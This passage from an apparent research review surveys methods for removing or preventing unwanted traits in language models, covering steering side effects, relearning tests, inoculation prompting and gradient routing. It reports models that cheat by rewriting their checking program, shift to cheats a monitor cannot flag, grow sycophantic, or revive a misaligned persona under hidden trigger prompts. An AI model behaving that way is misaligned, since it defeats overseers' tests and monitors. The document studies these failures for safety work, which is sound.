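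Finding such components in a real model is the hard part, because a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) presents a method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), and applies it to a small language model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai found in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) that VPD did not carry over well to larger models. Their own method ties each component to a feature in the activations, so the component is used only when that feature is active.

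Cao and colleagues measured selectivity by choosing a feature, deleting the components that most affected it, and dividing the change in that feature by the change in all the others. In one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, their edits were 6.7 times as selective as deleting the same number of random components for single features, and 11.1 times as selective for groups of features. Edits based on VPD were slightly less selective than random ones, at 0.9 times for single features and 0.8 times for groups.

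These ratios make the method look more selective than it is. Even with the new method, the chosen feature changed only about 5% as much as all the other features combined. There are thousands of other features, so each may change very little, but the edit is still far from changing the chosen feature alone. The experiment also tested single features in one matrix, and a trait may involve many features across dozens of matrices. Cao and colleagues suggest comparing a model's components before and after fine-tuning, which would be a natural way to look for a newly acquired habit, but they leave this for later work.

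Some researchers instead train networks whose weights are easier to understand from the start. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied a transformer in which most weights are zero, and could describe the purpose of 12% to 31% of its weights in a single short phrase. Training this way doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

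Decomposition may have particular trouble with broad dispositions, because it separates mechanisms largely by when the network uses them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expects VPD to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all used on every token of every prompt. A preference for creature words that appears only after a playful prompt might show up as its own component. A general warmth towards the user, which slightly affects every sentence the model writes, would always be in use, as would the machinery for grammar.

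## How can one tell whether a removal worked?

Most of the edits described so far looked successful on the test their designers had in mind. But to count as excision, an edit must leave other behaviour intact, remove the trait in every context, and keep it from returning easily. Each of these conditions needs its own test, because edits and other remedies have often met one and failed another.

### Is other behaviour intact?

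Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, one at a time, and tested its general knowledge (using MMLU), medical knowledge and biases. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed with steering factors between −5 and 5, but it fell sharply beyond that range, and some extreme settings made the model unusable.

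Even within the safe range, features affected the model's answers on subjects they seemed to have little to do with. Moving a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The researchers had labelled the features according to the texts that activate them, and these labels were a poor guide to the effects of turning the features up.

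The safe range was the same for all 29 features, which suggests that the loss of ability came from the size of the disturbance and not from what any feature represents. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) supports this explanation. Steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards refusal lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning, although the model never refused a benchmark question. Steering an unrelated feature lowered the scores by a similar amount. Without that control, one might have concluded that refusal and reasoning share a mechanism.

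A much larger survey came from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, such as giving concise answers, admitting uncertainty and showing initiative, and measured how steering each one affected all the others in three open models:

1. Find the range of steering strengths over which the model still writes normally.
2. At five strengths within that range, generate four answers to each of 96 prompts.
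3. Have another model score every answer on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4.
4. For each behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases, and multiply its slope by the width of the range.

If the politeness score rises by 0.02 points per unit of steering strength and the range is 10 units wide, the side effect is 0.2 points. On average, steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others, depending on the model. The median significant change was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

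A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering. Answers tended to become more elaborate or more terse, whatever behaviour the researchers targeted. An edit could therefore make a verbal tic rarer per answer just by shortening the answers.

The survey also found that the geometry of directions predicts side effects poorly. The overlap between two directions is the same in either order (v·u = u·v), so a forecast based on overlap alone must predict that steering either behaviour has the same effect on the other. Yet among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained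 at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

A more successful method uses only text from the unsteered model to estimate how a change will spread to later layers. It correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. These predictions could help a developer decide what to test, but they are far too unreliable to replace the tests.

### Why a broad score can miss a narrow loss

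Developers often check an edit with a general exam such as MMLU. If only ten of an exam's 1,000 questions depend on some ability, losing that ability completely lowers the score by one percentage point. An exam may also not test the ability at all. Removing ten neurons from Qwen3.5-2B stopped it from correcting common misconceptions, which a multiple-choice exam could easily have missed.

Averages can also hide losses because gains elsewhere cancel them. For this reason Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, squared the changes before averaging them:

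side effects = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

If one score rises by 20 points and another falls by 20, the ordinary average change is zero, but this measure gives 20. The researchers applied five steering methods to three models to change refusal, hallucination or bias, and used 18 datasets to see what else changed. In their main experiments, they rejected any setting that substantially altered the model's next-word predictions on ordinary instructions.

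The remaining settings changed reasoning scores by less than 2 points on average. Social behaviours, which included sycophancy and claiming human traits, changed by more than 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5 in the other two models. In the worst case in the whole study, social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted political opinions, to the left in one model and to the right in another. A developer who tested only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these changes, and social behaviours are the most closely related to the traits that developers want to remove.

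Applying the steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases reduced side effects in most settings, but didn't eliminate them. It worked poorly for bias, because the test for resemblance also flagged ordinary prompts.

An aggregate score can make an intervention look successful when it changed the wrong thing. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared steering against stereotypes in models with and without fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the models with only pretraining, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs, which the aggregate scores hid.

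Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, recommend testing for side effects at three levels. The first and broadest is whether the model is still fluent and capable. The second is whether closely related behaviour has survived. For example, a model steered away from refusing harmless requests should still refuse dangerous ones. The third is whether that related behaviour also survives when the prompts change, which they found almost no earlier work had tested. For an edit against goblins, the related behaviour would include playful metaphors and competent fantasy writing, and a developer would need to test both under several personalities and in long conversations.

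### Is an edit better than an instruction?

An edit may have few side effects and still be worse than simply telling the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared the options for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f), and combined the scores as

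3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so failure on any one of them lowers it sharply. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets zero. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.741 |
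| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The difference between averages is computed in basically the same way as a persona vector. It was excellent at detecting concepts (0.942, where 0.5 is guessing) but poor at producing them, so a direction that detects a concept well may be of little use for controlling the model. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

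*What Can We Actually Steer?* reports a similar loss of answer quality. Steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. With two kinds of prompt instead, the model scored 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence.

Later work has improved on some of these results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the score for sparse autoencoder features by choosing ones that affect the output, not just ones that respond to the right text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and set each feature's strength separately. Their features roughly matched LoRA but still trailed prompting. They describe this kind of steering as controlled damage, which makes it more useful for research than for products. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*,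 reproduced basic feature steering in Llama 3.1 8B, but found that it depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context.

These comparisons are only loosely relevant to removing a trait. AxBench tests whether a method can add a concept, and its concepts come from sparse autoencoder features. A concept such as "terms related to apple trees" is closer to a verbal tic than to a character trait. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that such concepts are often very narrow and that the test prompts were not designed for particular concepts.

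In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested suppression. They trained steering vectors on pairs of answers with and without a concept, then subtracted the vectors while the model answered prompts written to elicit the concept. Instructing the model to avoid the concept worked better, scoring 1.258 in Gemma-3-27B against 1.031 for steering.

Steering beat prompting instead when users tried to talk the model out of its instructions. In a test with 20 rules about how to write, the best prompt-based defence in Gemma-3-27B scored 0.275, while steering scored 0.734. Larger models were more vulnerable, apparently because they are also better at following the user's instructions. So the better method depends on which prompts the test includes. An instruction never to mention goblins may be enough when users cooperate, but it can fail when someone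 tells the model to ignore it.

### Is the trait absent in every context?

The prompts that testers naturally think of may be the ones on which a remedy works best. Dubiński and colleagues studied this problem with emergent misalignment. They used eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and then changed the prompts to resemble the data that had caused the bad behaviour. They tested three common remedies:

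- mixing the bad training examples with good ones
- training on good examples afterwards
- changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable or expected

The table gives the share of misaligned answers. For the recipes, the prompts resembling the training data were about fish or the sea. For the mixed code and the later retraining, they used a system prompt asking the model to put its answer in a Python string. For the teaching examples, they included a note that the answer was for a class.

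| Training | Model | Standard questions | Prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
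| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing ordinary chat data into the insecure-code training set gave the most misleading results. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 25.0%. The small amount of chat data had apparently taught the model to behave well in ordinary chats.

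Retraining afterwards worked much better, removing most of the disposition but not all of it. A rate of 0.41% is about ten times the rate on standard questions, but it is still a very large improvement for a model trained only on insecure code. In earlier work that Dubiński and colleagues cite, such a model gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions and 65% of those in a coding context.

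A general test of truthfulness would not have revealed the problem. The model trained on fish recipes did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers when told that the answer was for a class, so the prompts alone did not cause the problem.

The third remedy includes inoculation prompting, in which developers train the model with a system prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then leave the prompt out when people use the model. This reduced misalignment in ordinary use, but GPT-4.1 models trained this way on insecure code still misbehaved under harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not.

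Some of the prompts that brought a trait back would have been very hard to guess. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned a Hitler persona that appeared when a question asked for answers in a particular format. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Ten other models were trained with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, seven of the ten gave the name at most 1% of the time. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to close to 100%, and the rate was also substantial under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". However, the results varied greatly between training runs, and in models trained with a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the test prompt had very similar wording.

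The side effects of inoculation were smaller when the training data resembled what the model would write anyway. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, either from its own false answers or from another model's. Under the original inoculation prompt, it then gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the standard questions after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the prompt or under one with the opposite meaning.

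These are all training methods, and a direct edit might behave differently. But a developer who uses ordinary prompts both to find a direction or set of neurons and to test the edit runs the same risk. Dubiński and colleagues think training produces both a general tendency and habits tied to particular contexts, and that common remedies mainly reduce the general tendency.

Testing more answers gives only limited evidence that a trait is gone. If a model shows the trait in a proportion p of its answers, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 800 clean answers are still consistent with a rate of nearly 0.4%. Answers to the same few questions also don't represent everything people ask. After the retraining on 10,000 chat answers, the remaining misalignment under the coding prompt came from only two of the eight questions, so even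 a million answers to the other six would have shown almost none of it.

The most useful clues to where a trait might survive removal come from the training data that produced it. OpenAI knew that its models' mentions of goblins had come from a reward for the Nerdy personality, so it could test playful prompts first. A developer who doesn't know the source has to search much more widely.

### Does the trait come back easily?

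A relearning test gives the same small amount of extra training to an edited model and to a similar one that never had the trait, then measures which shows the trait sooner. Nadaf tested how easily steering could revive a persona by adding a persona direction back to the activations, but training can also revive a trait in ways that steering does not.

Unlearning research, which tries to make a model forget particular training data, has several such tests. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) made models forget a tenth of a dataset, then fine-tuned them on a tenth of the forgotten part. It measured how much of a forgotten answer a model had to be given before it could complete the rest, and compared the results with those of a model trained only on the other nine-tenths of the dataset. One method's results stayed close to the comparison model's throughout the fine-tuning, which is the result one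 would want for an edited trait.

With many methods, a little further training restores some of the lost accuracy. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten material to below 0.40, close to the 0.35 expected from guessing. After one pass of training on similar but different examples, accuracy was back above 0.45, and after five passes it was around 0.50. The paper's own method stayed below 0.40. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that Lucki and colleagues evaluated existing methods and concluded that they mainly obscure knowledge rather than remove it.

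The most convincing tests retrain the model on material that does not contain the knowledge meant to be removed. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used 200 general questions about subjects such as history and sport. An earlier method, designed to resist relearning, had reduced a measure of the targeted knowledge to 15%, but this retraining raised the measure to 58%. The new examples could not have taught the model the missing answers, so most of those answers must still have been in the weights.

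This is also a practical problem, because companies often fine-tune finished models. *BLUR* (2025) warns that such harmless training can accidentally undo unlearning, even when the new text is only loosely related to the unlearned material.

Results are harder to interpret when the test retrains a model on the forgotten material itself. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.970 out of 1 on one ordinary unlearning test, ahead of seven other methods, the best of which scored 0.828. Both methods did worse after the researchers retrained the models on the forgotten data. But any model would learn the answers from that data, so only a comparison with a model that had never seen it before could show how much had survived the unlearning.

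The size of the rebound can also mislead. Suppose one edit reduces accuracy to 40% and retraining raises it to 60%, while another reduces it to 10% and retraining raises it to 50%. The second edit has the larger rebound (40 points against 20), but its model is still less accurate after retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions of the models that start from nearly the same accuracy, and measures recovery on questions not used in the retraining.

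Slow relearning does not prove that a trait is gone, either. An edit might move the weights so far that restoring the old behaviour takes many steps, as *Spectral Unlearning* suggests for its own method, or it might damage the model's ability to learn anything. Teaching both models an unrelated habit would help detect such damage.

### A worked example: removing a goblin habit

Suppose a developer has edited a model that mentions goblins for no good reason. *All the numbers in this example are invented.* The developer chose the edit using one set of prompts and now tests it on others, with four kinds of model:

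- the original model, which has the habit
- the edited model
- 20 copies with random edits of the same size, in parts of the network that are about as active as the edited parts
- a version saved before the training that caused the habit

The last of these gives the baseline rate. It is an imperfect comparison because it also lacks whatever else the model learned afterwards, but retraining a large model without the faulty reward would be very expensive.

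The test uses 2,000 matched pairs of prompts. The first prompt in each pair gives no reason to mention a goblin ("Write an advertisement for an oven"), and the second does ("Write an advertisement for an oven made by goblins"). Annotators who don't know which model wrote an answer judge whether each mention is appropriate. The developer also repeats the first prompts with a playful system prompt, because the habit began in playful answers.

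| Share of answers with… | Original | Edited | Random edits (average) | Never had the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unwarranted goblin | 3.0% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| An unwarranted creature of any kind | 4.0% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| An unwarranted goblin, with the playful prompt | 22.0% | 9.0% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| An appropriate goblin, when the prompt calls for one | 96% | 71% | 95% | 95% |

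The baseline makes it possible to calculate how much of the excess the edit removed:

(original − edited) / (original − never had the habit)

For goblins in ordinary answers, this is 2.8 / 2.9, or 97%. The remaining difference from the baseline, four answers against two, could easily be chance. The random edits did almost nothing, so the improvement does not come from disturbing the model in general. Judged by these tests alone, the edit would look like a complete success.

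The results in the other rows are weaker. The edit removed only 65% of the excess when the count included raccoons, trolls and other creatures, and only 60% of the excess goblins under the playful prompt. It also made the model worse at mentioning goblins when someone asked for them, which the random edits did not do, so it seems to have suppressed the word as well as the habit. The developer should also compare mentions per thousand words.

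Other unusual contexts are worth trying too, including long conversations, other languages, code comments and a direct request to ignore earlier instructions. A few hundred varied prompts like these would probably reveal more than another 2,000 ordinary ones.

In the retraining test, the developer fine-tunes the edited model and the baseline model on small sets of answers that mention goblins, then measures how often each model brings up goblins where they don't belong when answering new questions.

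| Training examples | Edited model | Never had the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 19% | 2% |
| 200 | 34% | 21% |

The edited model regains more of the habit from ten examples than the baseline learns from 50. To check that the edited model doesn't just learn any habit faster, the developer also teaches both models to mention lighthouses, and they learn at the same speed. The developer then trains fresh copies of both on 100 playful answers that mention no creatures. After this training, the edited model mentions goblins in 5% of its answers and the baseline in 0.2%. The training answers had no goblins to copy, so the edited weights must still have linked playfulness to goblins.

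This edit reduced the habit but did not remove it. The developer might reasonably release the model anyway, since an occasional mention of a goblin does little harm, but would first want to repair the model's fantasy writing. The developer would also have to rerun the tests after every later round of training.

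## Is it easier to keep a trait from forming during training?

Anyone editing a finished model has to deal with all the changes training has already made to its weights. A developer who intervenes during training may be able to prevent most of them.

At each step, training adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the loss fastest. A model could fit examples of bad financial advice either by becoming reckless in general or by changing only its answers about money. If the developer blocks the first change, training has to make the second, and once that fits the examples, little loss remains for the general trait to reduce. Nadaf's results are consistent with this explanation. Projecting persona directions out during fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely, while projecting them out of a finished model removed only about a third of it.

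But prevention may also be harder than removal. A finished model's weights don't change after an edit, whereas training that continues under a restriction can still produce the trait in any way the restriction doesn't block.

### Why a broad trait can be easier to learn than a narrow one

A model trained on bad car advice often becomes malicious in general, which is odd because it could fit the training data by giving bad advice only about cars. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the general solution fits the data with a lower loss and is more stable. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies characters the model already knows. If so, amplifying a character everywhere is a single change, while amplifying it only for questions about cars also requires a link to whatever recognises those questions.

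Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, measured this pull in Qwen2.5-32B. Before any fine-tuning, they shifted the model's activations along a direction associated with a misaligned persona and recorded how the loss on insecure code changed. The slope was −0.52, so moving towards the persona made insecure code easier to predict. The slope along a random direction was about zero. However, the slope for secure code was −0.37, and training on secure code produces almost no misalignment, so most of the pull seems to have little to do with harm.

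Training more of the model's weights also reduced misalignment. With LoRA adapters of rank 1, 10.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This fell to 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64, and about 0.3% with full fine-tuning on the same data. After full fine-tuning, the slope along the persona direction was only −0.004. With enough weights to adjust, training apparently produced a narrow solution, and the persona no longer helped.

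Full fine-tuning does not always prevent misalignment, though. The same model gave misaligned answers 22% of the time after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o. The smaller 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 also did not show the pattern across ranks.

### Projecting a direction out while training runs

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which blocks the broad solution directly. As Drake and Eberstadt describe it, the method works as follows:

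1. Find candidate directions in the activations, using principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder.
2. Interpret the candidates and choose the ones that stand for something unwanted.
3. Project those directions out of the activations on every pass through the model during fine-tuning.
4. Stop projecting, and test the model as it is.

The projection does more than hide the direction from later layers. Let h′ = h − (v·h)v be the projected activation, and let g describe how the loss responds to small changes in h′. By the chain rule, the loss responds to small changes in h according to

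g − (v·g)v

which has no component along v. The weights that write to the stream just before the projection therefore get no signal to write more along v, or less. Because the projection stops before the model goes into use, the model should also keep whatever it used the direction for beforehand, such as writing villains.

Casademunt and colleagues reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-weight Mistral model. Drake and Eberstadt got a smaller effect by projecting out a single direction, taken from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code about as often as the one trained with the random projection. They trained only one model in each condition.

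Choosing the wrong direction can be worse than doing nothing. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studied a 32-billion-weight OLMo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced misalignment, but removing a direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code increased it. The paper tested this on finished models, but the same problem could arise during training. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from four kinds of bad data, after correcting for directions in which all activations vary a lot. The closest pair, code and medicine, overlapped by 0.27, and every other pair overlapped by 0.12 or less.

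### How steering away from a trait strengthened it

Drake and Eberstadt also subtracted the persona direction while fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, then tested the model without steering. The share of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs, and by at least 23 points in every run. Steering along random directions during training left misalignment at or below its usual level.

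Subtracting the trait's direction, v, during training is the reverse of preventative steering, which adds it. If fitting the data requires a shift of 3 units along v and the researchers subtract 4 throughout training, the weights have to produce a shift of 7, all of which remains when the steering stops. Training can compensate in this way because subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, whereas projection removes the gradient along v, so this compensation doesn't occur.

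Drake and Eberstadt instead think that removing a persona direction helps when the bad data is covert, like insecure code, and can backfire when the data is openly harmful, like bad medical advice. But they didn't project the direction out while training on the medical data. Nadaf's projection prevented misalignment from risky financial advice, which Drake and Eberstadt also class as openly harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that steering away from the direction drives activations along it to large negative values. Projection doesn't, and this difference seems to explain the conflicting results better than the type of data does. The experiments used different models, so a direct comparison would still be useful.

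### Penalising the features behind a trait

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, discouraged the trait with a penalty instead of removing its direction. They first let the trait form by training Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice, then looked for sparse autoencoder features at layer 20 whose activity had changed. They kept features if steering with them could make the original model misaligned and steering the other way could repair the misaligned model. From these they chose the 20 with the strongest effects on otherwise coherent text.

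They then went back to the original model and started training again, with an extra term in the loss. For a feature that had become more active in the misaligned model, the term is

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's current value, z₀ is its value in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text, and λ sets the strength. If z₀ = 2, a rise to 5 costs 9λ and a fall to 1 costs nothing. Features that had become less active get the opposite penalty.

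Without the penalty, 40% of answers on other subjects were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. With a very strong penalty, only 2.8% were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 avoided most of the incoherence. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment in six other domains, such as bad legal and career advice, where a strong penalty cut it by 93% on average. Penalising random features did not help.

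The models still gave the bad advice they had learned, only slightly less often. This is much better evidence of separability than Nadaf's experiment, in which the projection also eliminated the bad financial advice. When models did about equally well on the training task, the penalty reduced misalignment more than preventative steering, inoculation prompting or a general penalty for departing from the original model.

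These results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. It also came back when they froze the layers after layer 20 to test whether those layers had learned to get around the penalty. Replacing the layer 20 activations with the original model's for each word generated eliminated the misalignment, so the signal was still passing through that layer. When they repeated their search on the model whose misalignment had returned, they found new features at layer 20 that could steer misalignment. Penalising both the old and new features kept misalignment lower over the longer training but did not prevent it.

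So the trait developed most easily through the 20 features, but it could also develop in other ways. A developer who tests a model after only a short training run could easily conclude that the trait will not form when it is only delayed.

### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting means adding a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and leaving it out after training. It doesn't require access to the model's activations. Two teams had the idea at about the same time and gave their papers the same title.

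Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinarily, the model would then use both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it answered later questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

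Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to correct. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it, and the push on that word's score is 1 − p. If the instruction raises a Spanish word's probability from 0.02 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.05. The instruction barely makes capitals more likely, so the model still learns to use them.

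Inoculation works only if the prompt describes the trait. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets, including one that contained only eccentric tastes in art and music. A prompt worded much like a successful one had no effect when it did not mention flaws in the code. After Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" inoculated it against speaking Spanish. A similar test with a character called Alice, who used capitals, worked less well.

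In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B on problems in which the user proposed an answer and was always right. The model became sycophantic, agreeing with wrong answers too. Telling it during training to "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the sycophancy. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, which is worrying because the wording has to be chosen in advance.

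Most instructions to praise the user reduced praise but did not reduce agreement with wrong answers. Both are part of what people call sycophancy, so training can evidently suppress one part without the other. A developer who inoculated against "flattery" might therefore still end up with a model that agrees with wrong answers.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that strongly bring out the trait before training. How strongly a prompt brought out the trait correlated with how well it worked as an inoculation (0.57 to 0.90), except in one model that didn't follow the instructions at all. Early experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, as it does with BLOCK-EM. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to show the bad behaviour when asked to.

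The trait often survives in some contexts. Tan and colleagues brought misalignment back with the prompt "You write secure code", and Dubiński and colleagues found other harmless prompts that did the same. Inoculation can also suppress more than the developer intended. When Drake and Eberstadt described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero, but the share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from about 28% to 10%. That second drop is welcome, but it shows that the prompt did not isolate the broad trait from the narrow one.

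Training rewarded goblins only when OpenAI's Nerdy prompt was present, but the prompt probably didn't work as an accidental inoculation. It contained an instruction to be playful and no mention of creatures, so it likely did little to make goblins less surprising.

### Giving the trait its own weights

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted behaviour, but controls where. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of the training signal depending on the example. In the simplest version, each weight w changes by

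−η · m · g

where η is the step size, g is the gradient and m is 0 or 1. For examples of the unwanted behaviour, m is 1 only for a set of weights reserved for it. After training, the developer deletes those weights. This avoids the search for the trait's location, because the developer chose the location beforehand.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model so that, in 13 of its layers, the word "California" could affect only the weights that write to one coordinate of the residual stream. That coordinate also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not restricted those words. They call this absorption. Once the reserved weights contain something useful for related examples, the model uses it for those too, which reduces the pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere. Absorption matters because a developer can rarely label every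 example of a trait.

Deleting the weights can do a lot of damage. Researchers routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. The deletion impaired the model's predictions on general text at least as much as on virology. Brief further training restored its predictions on general text, but the model remained worse at virology even after they retrained it on two virology examples.

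The best evidence that timing matters comes from a later version of the method. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used it to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text the model needed to regain normal performance. It needed 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million when a standard unlearning method was applied to a finished model. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 92 million, so by this test the method was about as thorough as never teaching the subject. Training with the method took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

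All of this work concerns knowledge, as does *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), which moves hazardous knowledge into experts, parts of a model that can be removed. In 2024 the only behavioural example was a tiny network that moved around a five-by-five grid. Cloud and colleagues trained it to reach two kinds of square, with a separate module for each, and could then keep only the module for the kind they wanted.

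### From knowledge to behaviour

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the method to cheating in much larger models. They add two adapters to a model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flags some of the answers that cheat. Flagged answers update only the adapter to be deleted, while all other answers update both. They also train the model with only the kept adapter switched on, usually on tasks where cheating is impossible, so that it works properly after the deletion.

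Their main test gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles, with a checking program that the model could rewrite. The monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat. When they penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using that method but used another on about 26% of puzzles. With gradient routing, it cheated on up to 38% of puzzles before they deleted the second adapter and on almost none afterwards. When tested after the deletion without the program that made cheating possible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they deleted an adapter without having routed anything to it, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles, so the routing was necessary.

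The monitor's blind spot did little harm here because the easy way to cheat already earned the full reward, so the model never took up the others. Ward and colleagues think absorption may also contribute in other settings, but describe their evidence as weak.

One of their smaller experiments tested something close to a verbal tic. They asked a model with 135 million weights simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and gave it extra reward for using words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor could not detect "indeed", so penalising flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" consistently, much as a penalty for "goblin" might make a model mention raccoons more often. Across this and five similar tasks, routing reduced the unwanted behaviour more than any other method they tried. However, models trained with routing often performed the intended task worse than models trained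 with a penalty, and two of the six tasks collapsed without the extra training of the first adapter.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half the records involved cheating, and they labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30% for the original model and for one trained only on honest examples. Without such a prompt, most methods produced similarly low rates of cheating. This is one training run, and a model that won't cheat when told to has also become somewhat less obedient.

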